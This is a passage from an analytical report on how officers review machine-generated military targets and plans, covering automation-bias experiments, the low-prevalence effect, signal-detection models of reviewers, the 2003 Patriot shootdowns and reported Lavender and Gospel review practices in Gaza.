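The parallel with targeting is limited, though. Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays constant, doubling the number of changes doubles the number reverted. Programmers can also run automatic tests before they accept a change, and users tend to complain when something breaks, so programmers can find and undo many faults. An approved strike has no such test beforehand, and a headquarters that doubled its strikes would learn whether its error rate had held steady only if people visited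 the sites afterwards and counted the dead.

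## Automation bias: experiments on deference to machine recommendations

An officer with plenty of time to examine a target may still approve a bad one because the software recommended it. This is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a target labeled "command post" when the latest image shows children playing in the yard. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. An officer who checks only the buildings that the software marks as sensitive may miss a clinic that is easy to find on the map.

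The psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues produced both errors in a 1999 experiment. University students flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring its gauges, some with the help of a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. When the computer failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about two-thirds of the time, although the accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

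### Experiments with military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), the largest recent military study, found strong evidence of the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to rely on it (Schneier on Security, *AI for Military Support*, 2026). Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and used a close replica of a real system that recommends targets. The aversion was especially strong when a strike threatened high collateral damage. Explaining the recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

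The large sample and realistic software make this the best evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer. But reluctance to approve the software's proposals doesn't show that officers can spot bad targets. Suppose they approve 90% of sound proposals and 60% of flawed ones when the proposals come from human analysts, but 75% of sound proposals and 45% of flawed ones when they come from software. Their distrust of the software lowers approval of both kinds by 15 percentage points, so it blocks good strikes as well as bad ones without making officers any better at telling them apart.

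In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often people followed wrong advice. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or younger. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. Participants then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

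Military education may explain some of the difference, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The cadets also got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little to lose by taking advice. The estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but the groups may differ in other ways.

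The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or machine, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so this habit would help cadets only if real test reports were honest.

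The paper also reports algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the public's. These figures probably overstate it, because the paper seems to include trials in which the cadet already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 easy trials with AI advice, which is close to the 516 the paper counts.

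Longer contact with an adviser does not necessarily make a machine more persuasive than a person. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced a choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 49% of cadets with a robot adviser and 48% of those with a human changed their answers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answers did so again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes show influence but can't be counted as errors. Some cadets may also have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked again, and the study had no group without advice for comparison.

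For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more when it was precise, under some human control and used for non-lethal purposes. Lushenko argues that this contradicts claims that service members defer to AI uncritically. But the survey measured attitudes rather than behavior, and an officer who sincerely values human control may still defer to a recommendation late in a long shift.

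### Tests with the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had earlier given the aircraft task to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the young people in the West Point comparison. Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. Some of those changes corrected mistakes, so the figure is not an error rate.

With AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched an estimated 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% in the middle of the scale and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people with a little knowledge become overconfident about AI, while those with more recognise its limits. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so there is little evidence about the most knowledgeable people.

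Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found far more deference. Their participants played drone operators. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant said from memory whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant answered again, then decided whether to fire a missile.

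| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

A humanlike appearance made little difference. Online, people reversed their identifications in 65% of disagreements even when the machine's answer appeared in a plain text box, which is closer to what an officer would see on a targeting screen. Participants in both experiments were somewhat less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which fits the greater caution about collateral damage in the Israeli study.

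The participants who deferred to the robot acted fairly sensibly, given what they believed. On average, they were only about 50% confident in their first answers, and the online group thought the robot was better at the task than they were. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence. They received no feedback on accuracy, and the robot's introduction included a warning that it could be wrong.

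The evidence available probably explains part of the difference from the cadets. The cadets could compare an aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants could not look at the symbol again. The two experiments also count errors differently, and the 58% and 67% cover only cases of disagreement, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Even so, a commander should expect more deference when officers receive a label without the image or report behind it.

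### What increases deference

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They attributed much of it to how people divide their attention. People monitor a machine less closely when they have other tasks to do at the same time. An officer who is answering radio calls while approving targets might therefore miss a contradiction that would be obvious on a quiet day.

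Time pressure worsens automation bias. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, warned in 2004 about software that helps operators redirect Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. An operator with only minutes to choose a missile for a new target may accept the computer's choice without looking for evidence against it. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds, but those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so time pressure alone does not explain the effect.

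Tiredness may affect people's confidence more than their reliance on automatic cues. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that people used the cues reasonably well. When tired, they did not rely on the cues more, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

People also defer more to a system with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an officer classifies 75% of targets correctly, the software classifies 95% correctly, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 yes-or-no classifications, the two would disagree about 275 times, and the software would be right in about 238 of those cases.

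An officer who always defers to the software will usually be right to do so, but in about 37 of the 275 disagreements, the officer had the correct answer and gave it up. Always overruling the software would be much worse. The officer would do best to look for more evidence in every disagreement, but a busy headquarters may not have time for that.

People also check less when they think someone else is responsible for checking. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Adding a second person may not help. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews made these errors as often as people working alone. In another experiment, people made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy. They have less incentive to avoid omissions, because people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.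 An officer may therefore worry less about missing a danger the software did not flag than about overruling a warning it gave.

### Experienced professionals

Medicine provides some of the clearest evidence on whether expertise protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

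| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists did much better than the others when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy still fell by almost 37 percentage points. These doctors were doing a familiar task with the image in front of them. The result suggests that an experienced image analyst might also fail to notice when a target has the wrong label, although the exact figures apply only to this experiment and its unusually high error rate.

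Other studies have found smaller losses. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points. If the AI were right in 90% of cases, accuracy would rise by an average of about 11.6 points (0.9 × 13.4 − 0.1 × 4.8). So people can make better decisions on average with a machine while becoming worse at catching its mistakes.

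There is less evidence about advice from language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when they used an advanced model to reach diagnoses. Fluent, confident prose plausibly makes bad advice more persuasive, including to a staff officer reading an argument for a COA, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that tested this directly.

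### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the best-known military example, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because the aircraft's flight path matched its criteria for one.

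The Patriot crew saw a track that appeared to be a missile coming towards them. The system had sent an electronic request for identification and received no friendly reply. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked wider information about friendly aircraft in the area. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the criteria for identifying these missiles were too broad. The crew had followed the self-defence rules, but their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

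On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found problems with identification signals and communication between air-defence units, and found that the system's operation was too automatic. Its task force wanted operators to take a larger part in decisions. Horowitz and Kahn likewise attribute the two shootdowns to a combination of human and machine failures, made easier by the practice of defaulting to automatic settings.

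The British findings make the Tornado a less clear example of misplaced trust than Talbert suggests, because the crew that fired on it had very little evidence that it wasn't a missile. Automation bias may have contributed to their decision to fire, but a more sceptical crew would still have faced an apparent missile and had no link to the units that could have corrected the error.

### When people distrust the machine

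Distrust of machines can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had supplied correct data about the airliner, but the crew misread the situation under extreme stress, and following the system more closely would have helped.

Some people object to advice simply because it comes from AI. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* tested 57 master's students in computer science with recommendations drawn from real Dutch cyber-security reports. The students tended to disagree more with recommendations presented as coming from AI. Their knowledge of machine learning made no difference. Students with more security expertise were more likely to agree with recommendations.

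People may also be more likely to accept advice that fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this with public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 people, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to bias.

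The same habit could be hard to detect in targeting. An officer who suspects everyone in a neighbourhood might accept the software's recommendations to add supposed militants to a list but query every recommendation to remove a name. The log would show a healthy mix of approvals and rejections, even though the officer had only used the software to confirm an existing belief.

Distrust is justified when the software is poor. US Central Command tested an AI recommendation engine in 2023, and its chief technology officer at the time, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that the engine often did worse than people at choosing weapons and the order of attack. The trial compared the engine's suggestions with human ones, so it did not show whether a staff would have followed the bad ones. In the Air Force's third sprint two years later, the best tool produced a much higher share of viable plans than the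 human crews. An officer who still judged such tools by the 2023 trial might reject good advice.

### How far the results apply to military staffs

The experiments suggest that training helps people resist wrong advice somewhat. Cadets followed such advice less often than the public, and experienced radiologists resisted it better than beginners, but both groups still followed it at times. No percentage from these studies can serve as an estimate of how often officers in a headquarters would defer, because most participants were not professional officers, their tasks lasted minutes, and nobody died as a result of their choices. An officer may be more careful because the stakes are higher, or may defer more because of pressure from superiors.

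The aircraft and drone experiments probably understate deference in two ways. Participants had to give their own answer before they received advice, but officers at a targeting screen often see the recommendation first and may never form an independent opinion. The advice in the experiments was also wrong far more often than a commander would tolerate from a system in regular use. Staff who have seen months of good recommendations may check less, and the rare bad one will be harder to find.

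Target identification is also easier to test than planning, because a participant can check an aircraft's tail against a guide, while an officer has no comparable way to check whether an enemy brigade will cross a river tomorrow. None of these experiments asked experienced commanders to review complete COAs containing known errors, so there is still no good measure of how often they would approve a bad plan because a machine recommended it.

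## Why reviewers miss rare errors in mostly correct plans

An officer who judges every plan independently, and has no particular faith in the software, will still miss some flawed ones. Psychologists have studied two reasons for this. The first is the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they monitor for them. The second is the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. In plan review the targets are flawed plans, so this effect depends on the base rate, the share of all proposals that are flawed.

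### How monitoring wears people down

In 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job, a clock with a single hand that moved in small, regular steps. People watched it for up to two hours and had to report the occasional double step. In results published in 1948, they missed about one in six of these in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

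Later experiments found that performance usually stops falling 20 to 35 minutes into the task, and that at least half of the decline occurs in the first 15 minutes. On very demanding tasks, the decline can begin within a few minutes. Monitoring is also hard work. People report more distress and less engagement after doing it, and harder tasks make both worse.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A commander's reminder to stay alert at the start of each shift therefore probably achieves very little.

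Researchers still disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may become more reluctant to report a signal when in doubt. In 1995, See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions and found that people did become worse at telling the two apart in most of them. Klein and Feltmate point out that someone who daydreams for five minutes reports nothing during that time, which is hard to distinguish statistically from a mixture of the other two explanations.

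The clock test is more like watching a live drone feed than reading a plan, because a double step is gone in a second, while a plan stays on the screen. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in the 1970s that signals that stay visible do not produce the vigilance decrement. The decrement is therefore a serious problem for an officer who supervises software while it carries out a plan, but probably a smaller one for an officer who approves plans at a desk, though the rarity of errors is a problem for both.

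### What happens when targets are rare

Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed the low-prevalence effect in 2005 with pictures a little like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that many of these misses were slips of the hand, made by people who had answered "no" dozens of times in a row and pressed "no" again just as they noticed the target. In their experiment, 20 young adults looked for a tool among other objects, and half of them could reverse their previous answer. That option removed most of the increase in misses. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity mattered much in radiology, where doctors spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and have time to catch a slip.

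Radiologists showed the effect anyway. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. Nine months later, six of the 14 radiologists read the same 100 mammograms in a single laboratory session.

| Who searched | Missed when half the cases had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
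|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues' participants | 7% | 30% (1% of cases) |
| Fleck and Mitroff's, no corrections | 10% | 31% (2% of cases) |
| Fleck and Mitroff's, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% (2% of cases) |
| Evans and colleagues' radiologists | 12% | 30% (about 1% of cases) |

All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic. The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. But the radiologists in the clinic thought they were looking at real patients, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

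### A reviewer as a signal detector

Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's ability to tell flawed plans from sound ones from the reviewer's willingness to stop a plan. Suppose that each plan leaves the reviewer with an impression of wrongness, x. For sound plans x varies around −d′/2, and for flawed plans around +d′/2, both in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages, d′, is the reviewer's sensitivity. The reviewer stops any plan whose x is above a criterion, c. Then

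P(stop | flawed) = Φ(d′/2 − c)

P(stop | sound) = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Psychologists call these probabilities the hit rate and the false-alarm rate.

Suppose a reviewer with a d′ of 2 checks 1,000 plans, 10 of them flawed. This reviewer is fairly good, since the radiologists' error rates imply a d′ of roughly 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. With c at 0, the reviewer stops about 8 of the 10 flawed plans but also 157 of the 990 good ones. About 95% of the stopped plans are therefore fine, and the staff who wrote them will complain. If the reviewer responds by moving c to 1, they stop only about 23 good plans, but they also stop only 5 of the flawed ones.

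The best criterion depends on the base rate, p. A flawed plan is e^(d′x) times as likely as a sound one to leave an impression of strength x. But sound plans outnumber flawed ones by (1 − p)/p, here 99 to 1. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the reviewer should stop a plan only when the impression is strong enough to outweigh those odds:

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

In the example, this gives a c of about 2.3. Out of every 1,000 plans, the reviewer then stops one of the ten bad ones and, on average, 0.5 good ones. That makes about 9.5 mistakes, compared with 10 if every plan were approved unread. A rational reviewer ordered to treat a needless delay as seriously as a bad approval will therefore approve nearly everything, and could reasonably question the point of reading the plans.

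Few commanders would say that delaying a good strike is as bad as bombing the wrong house. If a bad approval is k times as bad as a needless hold, the best criterion is ln[(1 − p)/(kp)] ÷ d′, and the results change considerably.

| Cost of a bad approval, in needless holds | Best c | Bad plans stopped, of 10 | Good plans stopped, of 990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4 | 16 |
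| 100 | 0 | 8 | 158 |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 10 | 556 |

The reviewer has the same skill in every row, but the chance of approving a sound plan exceeds the chance of approving a flawed one by 0.68 when c is 0 and by only 0.10 when c is 2.3. A commander can widen this gap without retraining anyone by making clear how much worse a bad approval is than a delay. But the commander must then provide time to recheck the plans that reviewers stop. If each recheck takes half an hour, a c of 0 means 83 hours of extra work per 1,000 plans.

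### How people actually set the criterion

Experiments show that reviewers shift c in the direction the formula suggests, even though they do not calculate it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter, so they needed much stronger evidence before reporting a target. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ either, which suggests that expertise offers little protection.

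The 1.8 figure is probably too high for real workplaces. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can indicate that weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and few reviewers outside a laboratory get that feedback.

Feedback can even reverse the effect of rarity on judgment. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people judge whether dots between blue and purple were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. People who received feedback called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Without feedback, the same people called more of them blue. This suggests that an officer who hears nothing about past decisions might become stricter as plans improve. But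 Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback in their search task and still found a 31% miss rate.

Officers usually get some feedback, though. Staff complain about a needless hold the same afternoon, but the officer may never learn that an approved plan was bad. According to *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search*, people seem to aim for equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and they find more targets when experimenters exaggerate how many they have missed. With the 1,000 plans above, an officer aiming for equal numbers would set c at about 1.5 and catch 3 of the 10 bad plans. If exaggerating misses makes people stricter, frequent complaints about delay probably make them more lenient.

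### The reliability paradox

A better planner produces fewer flawed plans, which gives the reviewer a reason to stop fewer plans. This is the reliability paradox, in which review gets weaker as the plans improve. Caruso and colleagues found that larger drops in prevalence produced larger shifts in the criterion, as the paradox predicts. Fewer bad plans may still get through, depending on how far the reviewer relaxes.

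Suppose an old planner gets 5% of its plans wrong, or 50 in 1,000. A reviewer with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0 stops about 42 of the bad plans and approves the other 8. A c of 0 is the best criterion if approving a bad plan is 19 times as harmful as needlessly holding a good one. Now suppose a new planner gets only 1% of its plans wrong.

If the reviewer still weighs missing a bad plan against holding up a good one in the same way, the best c rises to about 0.8. The share of bad plans caught drops from 84% to 57%, but there are only 10 to catch, so about 4 get through, which is fewer than before. The number of good plans held up also falls, from 151 to 34, so the commander is better off on both counts even though the review is weaker.

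If the reviewer instead drifts to a c of 2.3 after some quiet months, 9 of the 10 bad plans get through, slightly more than before the planner improved. A better planner lets more bad plans through whenever the miss rate rises by a larger factor than the base rate falls. Here the base rate fell fivefold and the miss rate rose from 16% to 90%. Since a miss rate cannot exceed 100%, a fivefold improvement in the planner can have this effect only if the reviewer used to miss fewer than 20% of the bad plans, so headquarters with good human review are most at risk.

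In the laboratory, the total number of misses usually falls as targets become rarer. Wolfe and colleagues' figures imply 35 missed targets per 1,000 pictures when targets were common and 3 when they were rare. The evidence is less clear for extremely rare targets. APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on about 200 million trials of a phone game in which players searched simulated luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the items appeared in exactly 1% and 0.15% of bags, 100,000 bags would produce 80 misses for the common item and 110 for the rare one. Both detection rates are averages across a range of frequencies and different items, so the comparison gives reason for concern that total misses can rise as targets become rarer, but it doesn't measure that effect.

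Approving more plans can also cancel the new planner's benefit. If the headquarters responds by approving five times as many, even the reviewer who relaxes sensibly lets about 22 bad plans through, compared with 8 under the old planner.

### Remedies from airports and hospitals

Many countries require airports to use Threat Image Projection, which inserts an image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was planted. Screeners whose monthly scores fall too low need extra training. Airports use the system mainly for training and monitoring, but the planted images may also help screeners find real threats.

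In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the experimenters added planted ones, and false alarms stayed rare. A single burst of practice in which half the displays had a target worked equally well. In another experiment, which used two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were the same kind as the real one.

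That experiment added 50 displays with planted targets to 250 real ones, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% in a headquarters where 1% of plans are flawed, someone would have to write about 320 flawed plans for every 1,000 real ones. Airports can use many planted images because screeners spend only a few seconds on each bag. Planting far fewer, as Evans and colleagues' study did with mammograms, can measure how much reviewers miss but probably won't change how they review.

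In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of high-prevalence practice with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. So disabling the "approve" button for 30 seconds is unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Giving officers a period in which to withdraw an approval looks more promising, given what Fleck and Mitroff found, but it would help only with slips the officer notices.

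Results from adding a second reviewer are mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which two searchers reduced the effect and another in which they did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each mammogram. In theory, two reviewers with a c of 1 who make independent errors would together stop 7.5 of the 10 bad plans and hold up 45 good ones, while a single reviewer would have to hold up about 92 good plans to stop as many bad ones. But both reviewers see the same long run of sound plans, so both will tend to relax, and each may rely on the other.

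The case for rotating reviewers comes from Mackworth's experiments, in which people recovered fully after a half-hour break. Rotation should help with tiredness, but a fresh officer faces the same base rate of errors as the one they replace. It may do more if people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) argue in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays.

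Changing the question can work better than asking people to try harder. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not a target was there, and the low-prevalence effect shrank dramatically. A headquarters could similarly ask the reviewer to name the weakest point of every plan. But the reviewer must then decide whether that point is bad enough to stop the plan, and Becker and colleagues report that the effect came back when other researchers added a yes-or-no decision of that kind. A written list of weak points would still at least give the commander something to examine.

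### Why a plan is harder to check than an image

Someone who plants a knife in an X-ray image knows exactly where it is, but experts often disagree about whether a plan is flawed, as the experienced planners who graded briefs for *MA-Bench* did. This disagreement makes it hard to plant a flaw that everyone will recognize. It also suggests that d′ is lower for plans than for images. With a d′ of 1 and a c of 0, the reviewer in the example would stop 7 of the 10 bad plans but also 305 good ones. If stopping a good plan were as bad as approving a bad one, the best criterion would be so strict that the reviewer would stop almost nothing.

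Flaws in plans also come in many kinds. A bridge may be too weak for the tanks, two units may need the same road, or the fuel may arrive a day late. If 1% of plans are flawed and there are ten equally common kinds of flaw, each kind appears in one plan in a thousand. At rates in that range, the phone-game players found 27% of items. Planted flaws will mostly help reviewers find similar flaws, so they offer little protection against a mistake nobody had thought of.

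Radiologists eventually get biopsy results for many of the cases they flag, but a reviewer of military plans may wait months for an outcome. That outcome may also be misleading, because a sound plan can fail in bad weather and a poor one can succeed against a weak enemy. Plans that the reviewer stops provide even less information because nobody carries them out. An officer accused of holding up a good plan therefore usually cannot show that it was bad.

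## Gaza: reported review times and approvals for Lavender and Gospel

The fullest public account of officers approving machine-generated targets in wartime comes from Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. It covers two systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

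Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation that +972 Magazine published with its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. Abraham spoke to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. The Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

### From surveillance data to a strike

| Step | What the officers described | What outsiders do not know |
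|---|---|---|
| Data | Mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents | Which records Lavender used and how old they were |
| Training | Examples of known militants | How many examples there were, and how many were wrong |
| Score | A rating from 1 to 100 for almost everyone | The features behind it and their weights |
| List | Everyone above a threshold that moved over time | The thresholds, and who approved each change |
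| Human check | For alleged junior militants, whether the person was a man | How many names officers rejected |
| Tracking | An alert from another program, "Where's Daddy?", when the person entered the family home | How often the alert was wrong or out of date |
| Strike | A civilian-harm check, a choice of bomb and an attack | How many people on the list forces attacked |

A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes features Lavender might use. Writing under a pen name, the commander suggested raising a person's score for sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. The book never mentions Lavender, whose actual features may differ. The commander also complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, but wrote that humans would still decide whether to attack.

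The officers told Abraham that Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A program trained on such examples will tend to flag similar civilians.

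The public knows less about how officers reviewed Gospel's proposals. The Israeli military said in November 2023 that Gospel gives a recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it to forces in the field. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report that Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". The 20-second review time often quoted in discussions of Gaza refers to Lavender.

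### The Gospel production figures

The best-known figure for Gospel comes from Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023. Kohavi said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a "machine" produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021, which would be about 730 times the old rate. He said that forces attacked half of those targets. But the "machine" was a targeting directorate that included hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as software.

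Other figures for the 2021 war suggest that the software contributed less. About 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck came from Gospel, or roughly 18 a day over 11 days. A lecturer interviewed by NPR estimated that 20 intelligence officers would produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while Gospel produced 200 in 10 to 12 days. By that estimate, Gospel was 50 to 120 times as fast.

None of these numbers measures how many targets were correct. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found a weakness in the training data after the 2021 war. Analysts had discarded intelligence they judged not to show a target, so the system had examples of targets but lacked examples of non-targets. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed this.

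### Twenty seconds per name

In earlier wars, before attacking someone at home, an officer had to cross-check evidence that the person was a senior Hamas fighter, find the address and establish when the person was there. The officers said this was manageable for a few dozen senior targets. Once the lowest-ranking fighters also became targets, the list grew to tens of thousands. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

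The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found it was right about 90% of the time. The army then gave general permission to use Lavender's lists. Officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked someone.

The remaining check for alleged junior militants was whether the target was a man, which an officer could tell from the person's voice. The military wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had probably made a mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. reported spending 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The 20-second figure is B.'s estimate for their own work, and nobody has published a measured average.

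This check could catch the error if a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son or brother. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes involved a phone passed to another man. Suppose a fifth of the people wrongly marked were women. An officer who approved every man and rejected every woman would approve all the correct names and 80% of the wrong ones, a gap of only 0.2 between the two approval rates. If all the wrongly marked people were men, the gap would be zero and the approval entirely nominal.

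Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. The table compares this with longer reviews, assuming 100 officers each review names for 12 hours a day.

| Time per name | Total staff hours | Time needed by 100 officers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 2 hours |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 | 5 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 31 days |

The targeting directorate had hundreds of people, though they had other work. It might have been able to spend ten minutes on each name if it accepted some delay, but that might still have been too short to establish whether someone was a fighter. B.'s workload also suggests there was time for longer checks, since sixty checks at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes and would not have filled a shift. If B.'s account is accurate, the checks were short mainly because the army required so little of them.

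### How much the 90% can establish

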